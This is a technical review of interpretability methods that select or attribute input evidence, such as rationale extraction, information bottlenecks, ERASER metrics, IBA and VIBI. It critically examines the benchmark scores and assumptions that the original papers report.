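The design in which a selector picks words and a predictor sees only those words comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their selector gives each word a keep probability, and training minimises the average of

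squared error of the predicted rating + λ₁ Σ m_t + λ₂ Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}|,

where m_t is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for every word kept. The λ₂ term adds one for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. Training uses the ratings but no marked passages.

"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" (Lei et al., 2016) tests its method on BeerAdvocate, a collection of 1.5 million reviews whose writers also rated each beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste. In 994 of the reviews, annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it discusses. Precision, the share of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect, was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, with 7% to 14% of the text selected. An ordinary attention model reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% on the same three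 aspects.

These scores are high, but the test is lenient. Any token in a sentence about smell counts as correct, including a comma or the word "smell", neither of which shows whether the smell was good. Precision also doesn't penalise a selector for leaving evidence out. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) used the same measure for a later version of the method.

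The training data were also easier than the full collection. Ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, and Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse the model. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other ratings, then picked the reviews with the largest errors. That left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, in which smell and taste ratings are much less correlated.

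### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence, and proposes common measures for them. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against documents and deciding from medical articles whether a treatment had an effect.

One measure is the F1 score for individual words, which combines precision and recall (the share of marked words that the model selects). Another is intersection over union (IOU), the number of words two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. A selected passage counts as a match if its IOU with a marked passage is above 0.5, and these matches give a second F1 score. If annotators mark a 20-word sentence and a model selects it together with the next 20 words, the IOU is exactly 0.5, so the passage does not count as a match.

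Annotators don't fully agree with each other. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority vote, the word-level F1 was 80% for film reviews and 62% for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ). For claim checking (the FEVER dataset), members of their team re-annotated a few documents and reached an F1 of 87% against the existing annotations. A model can therefore score well below 100% and still do as well as a person. Some datasets also mark only enough evidence to justify the label, so a model may lose points for selecting a different passage that is equally good. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for parts of several test sets.

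Agreement with annotators measures whether an explanation is plausible, which is different from whether it is faithful. ERASER therefore includes separate tests of faithfulness. Sufficiency, as *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes it, requires the selected passage alone to lead to the same prediction as the full text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the passage is removed:

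f(y|X) − f(y|X without S).

A correct explanation can still score low here if the remaining text contains a spurious pattern, as the background does in Spurious-Motif.

Low agreement with the passages people marked can show a problem that is not visible from accuracy alone. In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) deliberately initialized Lei and his co-authors' selector so that its choices partly revealed the label. After training, the model predicted palate with 87.6% accuracy, but the F1 of its selected words was only 8.8%, so the predictor was evidently inferring the label from the selector's pattern of choices.

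High agreement with what people mark is weaker evidence about the model. In Azzolin and colleagues' experiment with coloured corners, the explanation highlighted the digit, as a person would, although the prediction depended on the corners. If a model judges smell from passages about taste, a faithful explanation should highlight those passages, which lowers its agreement score.

### A bottleneck over sentences

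Paranjape and colleagues applied the information bottleneck to whole sentences. Their selector gives sentence j a keep probability p_j, and an independent coin flip decides whether the predictor receives it. The prior keeps every sentence with the same probability π, which corresponds to r in GSAT. Training minimises

E[−ln f(Y|S)] + β Σ KL(p_j‖π),

where the sum runs over sentences and each KL term follows the same formula as in GSAT.

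β is 1, and π is between 0.20 and 0.40, depending on the dataset. At π = 0.2, always keeping a sentence adds 1.61 nats to the loss, while always dropping it adds 0.22 nats. GSAT's usual prior instead penalises dropping an edge more than keeping it. Training uses the Gumbel-softmax trick to estimate gradients. At test time, the model keeps a fraction π of each document's sentences, choosing those with the highest p_j.

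Both networks start from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. BERT mixes information between words at every layer, so the predictor applies the mask at every layer to keep information in the dropped sentences from reaching the words that are kept.

The derivation omits a term from each sentence's KL divergence, −p_j ln P(x_j), which is the keep probability times how surprising the sentence is. Paranjape and colleagues assume that keep probability and surprise are uncorrelated, so they treat the average of this term as a constant, πH(X). But this is the only term that depends on what a sentence contains. Without it, the penalty for keeping a long, detailed sentence is the same as for keeping "I agree."

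In one of their experiments, they let the model learn π without the term, and it kept 98% of the sentences in film reviews and 96% in FEVER. When they restored the term as an adjustable penalty on π, the model kept 45% and 14%. So the short explanations in the main experiments come from the fixed π, and the rest of the compression term doesn't favour short ones.

### Gains over penalties on length

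The main comparison is with a capped norm penalty, which penalises the number of selected sentences only when their share rises above π. The table gives Paranjape and colleagues' test results. The task score is an F1 for the labels, and agreement is the IOU F1. "Full text" means that the predictor receives the whole text, all of which counts as selected in its agreement score. The last version is also trained on marked passages for 25% of the training examples. MultiRC is a set of reading questions, and Evidence Inference is the set of medical articles.

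| Dataset | Task: full text | Task: capped norm | Task: bottleneck | Task: 25% marked | Agreement: full text | Agreement: capped norm | Agreement: bottleneck | Agreement: 25% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 36.2 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 66.6 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 29.2 | 21.8 | 24.3 | 54.4 |
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 47.3 | 34.4 | 39.6 | 43.4 |
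| BoolQ | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 16.5 | 32.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

The bottleneck beats the capped penalty on both measures in every dataset. For the appearance of beers, agreement rises from 49.0% to 52.3%. Most gains are modest, at 0.4 to 2.2 points in the task score and 0.6 to 5.2 points in agreement. The paper reports relative gains in agreement of up to 80% over the capped penalty, but the gains in its test results are at most 25% for IOU F1 and 35% for word-level F1.

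On film reviews and MultiRC, the whole text matches the passages marked by annotators better than the bottleneck's selection does. Part of the reason may be that Paranjape and colleagues lowered the IOU threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so a selected passage can count as a match even if it is almost ten times as long as the marked one. But the stricter word-level F1 gives the same ranking, with 35.1% for the whole text and 27.5% for the bottleneck on film reviews. The bottleneck's word-level scores are also far below those of individual annotators, at 42.7% against 87% on FEVER and 12.8% against 62% on BoolQ.

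These models benefited indirectly from marked passages, though they didn't train on them. Paranjape and her co-authors chose the models' settings by agreement with annotators on validation data, and on the test set itself for beer reviews. Someone without marked passages could not tune π this way.

### How decided the selector is

A calculation that is not in the paper suggests that the selector remains undecided during training. Suppose a label has two equally common values and a single sentence determines it. Showing that sentence can lower the average cross-entropy by at most 0.69 nats, whereas always keeping it adds 1.61 nats to the penalty. By the formula derived earlier for GSAT, the best keep probability is

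p = σ(ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.69) ≈ 0.33.

During training, the predictor would receive even a decisive sentence in only a third of the draws, though that sentence would still rank first and be selected at test time.

The published results are consistent with this. If every sentence had a keep probability of exactly π, the number of selected sentences would have a standard deviation of √(nπ(1 − π)) across draws, where n is the number of sentences. With the maximum document lengths that Paranjape and her co-authors list, this gives 1.26 sentences for FEVER (they report 1.24), 1.68 for MultiRC (1.67), 2.94 for film reviews (3.02), 2.00 for BoolQ (1.91) and 1.79 for Evidence Inference (1.61). They call their figures variances but give them in sentences, the unit of a standard deviation.

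Explanation lengths vary more with Paranjape and colleagues' method than with the capped penalty, which they take as a sign that their method adapts the length to each document. But coin flips that ignore the document would produce nearly the same spread, so the spread doesn't support that conclusion, though this doesn't prove that the keep probabilities are all close to π.

### Learning from some marked passages

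When a quarter of the training examples include marked passages, the model comes within a point of the full-text score on FEVER and MultiRC, and its agreement with the passages people marked rises by 21 and 30 points, respectively. The paper also counts BoolQ as a match, although the model's score there is 2.2 points below the full-text score and lower than without the annotations. On film reviews and Evidence Inference, the model still scores more than 5 points below the full-text score. One cause for Evidence Inference is that a preliminary step shortens each article, and only 51.8% of the shortened versions contain any marked evidence.

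This result gives little evidence about the bottleneck, because the version trained on marked passages replaces the compression term with one that rewards a high probability of keeping marked sentences. As printed, the new term doesn't penalise keeping unmarked ones. The fixed share π limits the explanation's length at test time.

Predictors trained and tested on only the marked passages do even better. They score 97.0% on film reviews and 85.9% on BoolQ, compared with 91.0% and 65.6% for the full text. This shows that the passages contain enough evidence and that predictors have trouble finding it in long documents. However, annotators mark passages that support the label, so their choice may itself reveal the label, as a selector's choice can.

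A model can also find the right passage and still misclassify the claim. One claim in FEVER is that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking. The document gives forced labour as a reason, but the model classified the claim as supported. Paranjape and colleagues think it probably treated "forced" and "unforced" as the same.

### When good beers smell and taste good

A review that praises a beer's taste usually praises its smell too, so a sentence about taste helps predict the smell rating. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with four yes/no variables. The brand's quality influences both taste and smell, and each matches it 90% of the time. The smell rating matches the described smell 90% of the time, so the taste predicts the smell rating correctly in 75.6% of reviews.

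They present this as a weakness of the maximum mutual information criterion (MMI), which selects whichever part has the highest I(S;Y) within a length limit. But the criterion makes the right choice in this example. The smell carries 0.53 bits about the rating and the taste 0.20, and each adds 1 bit to the compression term, so the information bottleneck also prefers the smell at any β below 0.53. The search can still fail. If the predictor first learns to use sentences about taste, the selector may settle on those sentences, just as a predictor that recognises only backgrounds can mislead the selector on Spurious-Motif.

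Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, give an example in which the criterion itself fails. In it, the smell determines the smell rating with 90% reliability, and the rating determines the reviewer's overall verdict with the same reliability. The description of the palate depends on both the smell and the verdict. All three parts then predict the rating with 90% accuracy. Each carries 0.53 bits about the rating and 1 bit about the input, so the smell scores no better than the other two under either MMI or the bottleneck.

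### Predictors with and without the environment

To break the tie, Chang and colleagues use data from several environments, such as reviews of different brands. They look for the selection with the highest I(S;Y) for which the environment E adds nothing about the label once S is known:

I(Y;E|S) = 0.

Two predictors receive the selected words, and one of them is also told the environment. If L is the cross-entropy of the first and L_E that of the second, the selector minimises

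L + λ h(L − L_E),

where h is an increasing function. When both predictors are ideal, the gap L − L_E equals I(Y;E|S). A selector that shows a sentence about palate gives the second predictor an advantage, because it can adjust for how closely palate and smell go together in each brand. A sentence about smell gives it none, on the assumption that reviewers turn smells into ratings in the same way everywhere.

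In Chang and colleagues' example, a second environment has slightly more good-smelling beers, 60% instead of 50%. This raises the probability that a positive overall verdict indicates a high rating from 90% to 92.6%, while the smell's reliability doesn't change. They conclude that this difference is enough to identify the two spurious parts. It is enough when either spurious part is selected alone, but not when the verdict is selected along with the smell. The rating depends on the smell, and the verdict on the rating, in the same way in both environments, so the smell and verdict together predict the rating equally well in both. Together they also carry 0.74 bits of information about the rating, so the criterion would select both if the length limit allowed. To exclude the verdict, the environments must also differ in how closely the verdict follows the rating.

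Chang and colleagues' first experiment meets this condition. They added a comma or a full stop to the start of each sentence in film reviews. The added punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other, and only 10% to 30% in the test data. Lei and colleagues' method selected the punctuation in 78.2% of test reviews and was 72.3% accurate. Invariant rationalization never selected it and was 87.1% accurate. Chang and colleagues left out a third method, which penalises evidence in the discarded text, because it would have had to select the punctuation, which is the drawback of comprehensiveness described earlier.

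For beer reviews, they built the environments from the ratings. One contained the quarter of reviews in which the other ratings best predict the target rating, and the other contained the next quarter. With 20 selected words, invariant rationalization had a higher F1 than their version of the original method: 53.5% compared with 12.3% for appearance, 42.6% with 34.3% for smell, and 48.0% with 21.6% for palate. The models' accuracy on validation reviews differed by less than 4 points, so accuracy alone would barely have distinguished them.

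### The d-separation criterion

Liu and colleagues wanted a criterion that doesn't need environments. In a causal graph, a third set of variables d-separates two others if fixing it blocks every path along which the two could be statistically related. In the beer example, the taste relates to the smell rating only through the brand and the smell, so fixing the smell d-separates them.

They prove that S contains every direct cause of the label exactly when S d-separates the label from the rest of the input. The proof assumes that the label has no causal effect on any part of the input. They call their criterion minimum conditional dependence, and in practice they minimise

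E[KL(p(y|X)‖p(y|S))]

together with penalties that keep S short and connected.

This average is I(X;Y|S), the missing information, which equals I(X;Y) − I(S;Y). Since I(X;Y) is fixed, minimising the missing information is the same as maximising I(S;Y), so the ideal solution is the same as for MMI, which the paper sets out to replace. Training differs because the predictor also learns from full reviews, which include sentences about smell even while the selector keeps choosing those about taste, and because the selector is trained to reproduce the predictor's output on the full review. This may well make the ideal solution easier to find.

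The assumption about the label is also doubtful for this dataset. Chang and his co-authors treat the overall verdict as an effect of the rating. If they are right, the verdict is still related to the rating even when the smell is fully known, so a selection that satisfies the d-separation criterion has to include the verdict.

### What is left after removal

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, by largely the same group, judges a selection by what remains without it. Its criterion maximises

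E[KL(p(y|X)‖p(y|X without S))],

the remaining discrepancy. Removing the sentence about taste changes nothing, because the sentence about smell is still there, so taste scores zero, just as irrelevant text does. Removing the smell changes the probabilities. The paper argues that this makes the search simpler, since a selector that starts on irrelevant text is no longer drawn towards spurious text.

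The numbers from the beer example show how the criteria differ. The bottleneck score uses β = 0.2.

| Selected part | I(S;Y), bits | Bottleneck score | Remaining discrepancy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Smell | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Smell and taste | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Selecting the taste alone scores zero, as intended. But once the smell has been selected, adding the taste raises the remaining discrepancy from 0.33 to 0.53 bits, while adding irrelevant text leaves it unchanged. The criterion thus treats spurious text as noise only while the true evidence is unselected. Once that evidence is selected, the criterion rewards adding the spurious text, as comprehensiveness does, and only the length limit prevents its selection. Adding the taste does not improve the MMI score, and the bottleneck penalises it.

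Unlike select-then-predict models, the method also doesn't guarantee that its prediction was made from the selected words alone. Its loss trains the predictor on full reviews and on reviews with the selection removed, but never on the selection itself.

### Scores beside the bottleneck

The next table gives word-level F1 on the original, correlated beer reviews, with about 10% of the text selected. The first three columns are for models with GRUs (small recurrent networks), and the last two are for models with BERT. The first row and the d-separation scores come from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*. The remaining scores come from *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, which includes several from other papers.

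| Method | Appearance, GRU | Smell, GRU | Palate, GRU | Appearance, BERT | Smell, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original select-then-predict, 2023 paper | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 | – | – |
| Original select-then-predict, 2024 paper | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 | 25.2 | 32.0 |
| Information bottleneck | – | – | – | 32.9 | 37.7 |
| Invariant rationalization | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| D-separation criterion | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 | – | – |
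| Remaining discrepancy | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 54.6 | 55.1 |

The sentences annotated for appearance make up about 18% of a review, so a method that selects 10% of the review can find little more than half of them. This limits F1 to about 70%, and the best scores are close to that.

The first two rows are for the same method and the same data. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues copied the original method's scores from earlier work, and their criterion beat it by 40 points on appearance and 29 on palate. In the 2024 paper, the original method's scores are much higher, and the lead shrinks to 4 points on appearance and less than 1 on palate. This is what one would expect if the two criteria have the same ideal solution. On smell the lead is still 22 points, but the original method's F1 has a standard deviation of 21.7 points over five runs, so some runs probably failed. Invariant rationalization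 scores much lower in the table than the method it was designed to improve, most likely because its scores are still the copied ones.

The remaining discrepancy criterion scores about 2 points higher than the d-separation criterion on appearance and smell, and 10 points higher on palate. When the methods select 30% of the text, the gap is less than 1 point on all three aspects. The smaller gap would be consistent with the remaining discrepancy criterion adding spurious text once it has selected all the true evidence, although any method that selects more than the marked share has to include unmarked text.

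The bottleneck has scores only in the BERT columns, where it beats the original method by 6 to 8 points. It scores 4 points lower than invariant rationalization on appearance and 4 to 5 points higher on smell, so these results are not evidence that using environments removes more spurious text than the bottleneck does. The remaining discrepancy method scores well above both, though its F1 on appearance varies by 8.8 points between runs.

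BERT makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Replacing the GRU with BERT, a far more capable network, lowered the original method's F1 for appearance on the less correlated reviews from 72.3% to 14.7%. In the same comparison, the bottleneck scored 20.5% with BERT and the d-separation criterion scored 87.1%. Liu and colleagues say the cause of such failures is unknown and that results with pretrained models depend heavily on the training settings. They recommend that researchers test their claims with small models until someone solves the problem.

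The reported F1 scores for the bottleneck on the appearance of beers are 20.5%, 32.9% and 53.1%, and the highest comes from its own designers. Some of the difference may come from the unit of selection. Paranjape and her co-authors select whole sentences, as the annotators did, so a correct choice matches the annotation completely. A method that selects only a few decisive words from a marked sentence has low recall because it misses the rest.

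## Tests on networks that are already trained

Most networks in use were trained on whole inputs and do not select parts of them, so finding out what such a network relies on means examining it after training. Post hoc methods based on the information bottleneck keep the network fixed and add noise to its signals until little information gets through beyond what is needed for the prediction.

### The network's output as the target

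In post hoc use, Y is the network's output instead of the true label, which can reverse which part of the input is selected when the data contain a spurious pattern. Suppose a network trained on the Spurious-Motif graphs with b = 0.9 predicts from the background alone, so that it labels every graph with a Ladder background as House. The background then carries all 1.58 bits of information about the output, while the motif carries only the 1.02 bits it shares with the background. Selecting either part adds 1.58 bits to the compression term, so the objective favors the background.

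| Selected part | Bits about the true label | Score for the true label, β = 0.5 | Bits about the network's output | Score for the output, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.22 |
| Background | 1.02 | 0.22 | 1.58 | 0.79 |

As with the cow and the grass, a built-in method should exclude the background, and a post hoc method should reveal that the network relies on it. An explanation of this network that highlighted the motif would be wrong, even if it looked sensible.

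Part of the problem with the GSAT theorem also disappears. The output of a network without random layers is a fixed function of the input, so there is no label noise for a background to predict. But many patterns can still lead to the same output, so the explanation that carries the least information about the input may omit something the network uses.

### Information bottleneck attribution

An image network turns a photograph into grids of numbers called feature maps. Each grid, or channel, responds to one kind of visual pattern, and each position in it corresponds roughly to a place in the photograph. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which replaces each number R in the feature maps of one layer with

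Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Here ε is Gaussian noise whose mean μ and standard deviation σ match those of this number across many images, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the signal passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. IBA can therefore fade a signal out gradually, whereas GSAT's random draws drop whole edges. Shrinking the signal as the noise grows keeps the values at roughly the size that later layers received during training.

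For a given R, the distribution of Z is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The prior is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it treats all the numbers as independent. If r = (R − μ)/σ measures how unusual the number is, the KL divergence in bits is

[−ln(1 − λ) + ½((1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1)] / ln 2.

| λ | Bits when R is average (r = 0) | Bits when R is two standard deviations from average (r = 2) |
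|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.993 | 6.50 | 9.35 |

The penalty grows without limit as λ approaches 1, because a number transmitted without noise can carry unlimited information. The penalty also depends on the number itself, unlike GSAT's.

IBA minimises the cross-entropy for the class being examined plus β times the sum of these penalties. In the per-image version, Schulz and colleagues fit a separate λ to every number in the feature maps of a single photograph. They start at λ ≈ 0.993, where the noise has almost no effect, and take ten optimisation steps, each with ten noisy copies of the image, so a heatmap requires 100 runs of the network. To produce the heatmap, they add up the bits over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph. In a picture of monkeys in a tree, the faces score up to 3 bits per pixel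 and the tree scores close to zero.

Some layers skip parts of their input, which breaks the heatmap into a grid, so Schulz and colleagues blur λ during the optimisation. They also observe that the network usually ends up assigning the target class a probability close to 1, and they infer that the noise removed only evidence against that class. The heatmap is therefore one-sided, as when REAL-X selects only the praise in a mixed review.

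The learned version trains a small second network on the whole training set to predict λ from feature maps at several depths, so it needs no optimisation for a new photograph. Schulz and colleagues still recommend the per-image version, which scored better in their tests.

### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues illustrate the purpose of IBA with a photograph of a locomotive. If a heatmap highlights the tracks, either the heatmap is inaccurate or the network recognises locomotives by their tracks. They argue that IBA can distinguish the two cases, because the number of bits it assigns to an area is an upper bound on the information that passes through from that area. If an area has zero bits and the network still predicts "locomotive", the network did not need that area.

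The guarantee is only that the network doesn't need information from the area to make its prediction. Schulz and colleagues add that it may still use that information when there is no noise. If the locomotive and the tracks are each enough for the prediction, IBA can remove either one, and the penalty favours removing whichever carries more bits. Schulz and colleagues mention the same problem for photographs with several objects of one class.

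Heatmaps are better at revealing spurious patterns than at ruling them out. If all the bits are on the tracks, the heatmap shows that the network can reach its prediction without the locomotive. But the network might still rely on the tracks when the heatmap has zero bits there, since it might classify an empty stretch of track as a locomotive.

The guarantee is also limited to positions in the feature maps, not pixels. Each position depends on a surrounding area of the photograph, so positions over the tracks can carry evidence from the locomotive. In experiments by Aniraj and colleagues, features at a bird's wing revealed attributes of its head, which suggests that this leakage can be large in some networks.

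Real heatmaps also contain values near zero instead of exact zeros, and these small amounts can add up across a feature map. The amount of noise IBA adds depends on β. Schulz and colleagues prefer a β of 10/k, where k is the number of values in the feature maps. When β is 1,000/k or more, the noise removes all the information and the probability of the correct class falls to zero.

### Localisation and removal

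Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with photographs from ImageNet. To test localisation, they used 11,849 photographs in which a hand-drawn box around the object covers less than a third of the picture. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it.

The removal test divides each photograph into square tiles and replaces them one by one with a constant value, once starting with the highest-ranked tile and once starting with the lowest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the network's output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two output curves. The removal scores below are for tiles of 14 × 14 pixels.

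| Method | Localisation, ResNet-50 | Localisation, VGG-16 | Removal, ResNet-50 | Removal, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.373 | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| IBA, per image | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| IBA, learned | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

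The competing methods in the table all use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Per-image IBA does much better than they do on localisation, but only about as well as Guided Grad-CAM on removal. Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by its removal score but ran the other methods with the settings their designers recommended, so IBA's small removal lead on VGG-16 is weak evidence that it works better.

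The localisation scores have the same weakness as agreement with annotators, because a box shows where the object is, not what the network uses.

A sanity check shows that poor explanations can also score well. Schulz and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomising only the last layer lowered the similarity of IBA's heatmaps by about 0.4. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation stayed similar even when a large part of the network was random, so they can explain little of what the network had learned. Yet guided backpropagation scores 0.515 on removal with ResNet-50, not far below IBA.

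### Explaining a network from its outputs

*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents VIBI, which uses only a network's inputs and outputs, whereas IBA needs access to the inside of the network. VIBI divides the input into chunks that people can recognise, such as words or small patches of pixels. A selector picks k chunks, and another network, the approximator, learns to reproduce the original network's output from them. The loss rewards agreement with that output and penalises the information that the selected chunks carry about the input.

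Without the penalty, VIBI is the same as L2X, so the effect of the penalty is what matters. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019) derive their bound on the compression term. With M as the mask that marks the chosen chunks, it is

I(S;X) ≤ I(M;X) + H(X).

But I(S;X) cannot exceed H(X), the entropy of the whole input, so this bound does not limit what the explanation contains. Training penalises only I(M;X), which measures how much the choice of chunks depends on the input. This penalty could still be useful, because label encoding relies on that dependence.

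However, it does not support the argument for the method. Bang and colleagues compare two explanations of a favourable film review, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking", and say that a penalty on information favours the second because the first is redundant. But a repeated word adds no bits, so a true information penalty would favour the repetition. The penalty VIBI uses in training does not distinguish between them, because it ignores the content of the chunks.

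The penalty seems to reduce leakage through soft masks. With six patches of 4 × 4 pixels per handwritten digit, the approximator given soft masks matched the original network on 95.7% of images for L2X and 95.6% for VIBI. When it received only the chosen patches, agreement fell to 51.1% for L2X and 70.1% for VIBI. So both methods pass a lot of information through patches that are not in the explanation, but VIBI passes less. When the approximator received only the five chosen words per film review, agreement was 63.8% for L2X and 65.7% for VIBI. L2X was ahead in one of the ten settings. Each figure is the best of three runs.

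Bang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw five words from a review and guessed whether the network had classified it as positive, negative or neutral. They were right 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words, 35.6% with L2X's and 33.8% with those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so VIBI's words helped modestly and the others barely helped. The test used only reviews that the network had classified correctly, so it does not show whether the words help people notice errors.

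For digits, 16 graduate students rated the highlighted patches from 0 to 5. VIBI averaged 3.53, a negligible advantage over the 3.45 average for an older gradient-based method.

Bang and colleagues propose using explanations to decide which predictions to trust. They trained a network to predict which immune-cell receptors bind to which protein fragments. It found 79% of the binding pairs in its own database but only 40% in another. Pairs in the second database got higher scores when VIBI highlighted the same amino acids as it did for a known receptor of the same fragment. The difference was clear for five of six fragments. Bang and colleagues conclude that a positive prediction with a matching explanation is safe to accept. But the pairs from the second database are known to bind, so the comparison doesn't test false positives.

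### Moving the bottleneck

IBA's heatmaps are blurry because they come from coarse feature maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows why applying the bottleneck near the input to sharpen them fails. The independent Gaussian prior fits deep layers reasonably well but early layers badly, so the bound overestimates the information in early layers and the optimisation adds too much noise. In one example, a broom disappears from the heatmap as the bottleneck moves towards the first layer. Because the size of the overestimate depends on the layer, bits measured at different depths can't be compared directly.

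InputIBA first runs IBA at a deep layer. It then looks for a pixel mask that produces the same distribution of deep features, and uses this mask as the prior for a second bottleneck on the input. If g is the prior mask's value at a pixel, keeping that pixel incurs IBA's usual penalty when g = 0 and no penalty when g = 1. The final heatmap therefore depends heavily on the result at the deep layer. The prior also changes from image to image, but the upper bound derived earlier requires the same prior for all inputs, so the bits no longer bound the mutual information across the dataset.

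Zhang and colleagues measured how concentrated the attribution is inside the object's box, averaged over many cut-offs. InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. Guided backpropagation scored 0.421, which again shows that localisation is a poor test of faithfulness. InputIBA also works on recurrent networks for text, whereas IBA gave high scores to every word of an example review. InputIBA takes 24 seconds per photograph on a high-end graphics card.

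Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, put the bottleneck inside BERT, usually after the ninth of its twelve layers. They removed the 11% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest scores from the input and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. On film reviews, it fell by 0.229 with their method, IBA, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, and 0.038 for LIME. IBA also produced the largest drop on two sets of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. On news articles, IBA's drop of 0.029 was the smallest of the three, although the paper's conclusion claims better results on all four datasets.

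The choice of layer makes a large difference. In a separate test on 1,000 film reviews, the bottleneck worked best after layers 1, 8 and 9. By layer 9, the vector at each token also contains information about other tokens, so a token can score high even if it doesn't matter itself. The removal test gives some protection against this error because it deletes tokens from the original input.

Some networks, such as CLIP, have no label to explain. CLIP converts images and captions into vectors and compares them. In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) replace the label with the other half of the pair. For an image, their method, M2IB, keeps the information that makes its vector similar to the caption's vector and adds noise to the rest. It does the same for the caption, using the image as the target.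 The heatmap therefore shows why CLIP gives an image and a caption a high similarity score. Wang and colleagues report that, on image-caption datasets, M2IB outperforms methods based on gradients, perturbations and attention.

M2IB uses noise with a mean of zero and one adjustable scale, whereas IBA matches the noise to each feature's own mean and variance. The later layers may therefore receive more unusual values under M2IB. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) proposes another version of the bottleneck for the same kind of network.

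### The objection to post hoc methods

Miao and colleagues argue that post hoc methods are suboptimal by design. Ordinary training finds a network that predicts well with no limit on information. The explanation method then keeps that network fixed and looks for the selection that best preserves its performance under an information limit. They call this a single projection from the unconstrained space to the constrained one. A selector and predictor that train together can adapt to each other over many steps, and may reach a much better solution.

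They give GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs as an example. Its loss stayed high throughout, which they attribute to a network that had never learned to process isolated subgraphs. They also found that post hoc explanations varied with the network's random seed, even though every network was about 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs and 90% on Mutag. The table gives explanation AUCs with standard deviations over ten seeds.

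| Method | Kind | BA-2Motifs (%) | Mutag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Post hoc | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 |
| PGExplainer | Post hoc | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 |
| GraphMask | Post hoc | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 |
| Yu and colleagues' deterministic selector | Built-in | 86.1 ± 28.4 | 91.0 ± 6.6 |
| DIR | Built-in | 82.8 ± 11.0 | 64.4 ± 28.8 |
| GSAT with GIN | Built-in | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 |

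GSAT is far more stable than the post hoc methods, but the other two built-in methods have the largest spreads in the table. Joint training alone therefore does not make explanations stable.

The variation in post hoc explanations also has two possible causes, because Miao and colleagues changed the seeds of both the network and the explanation method in each run. If two networks have learned to use different patterns, faithful explanations of them should differ. If only the method's seed changes, any difference is an error or a choice between equally good explanations. Repeating the explanation on a fixed network would separate the two causes.

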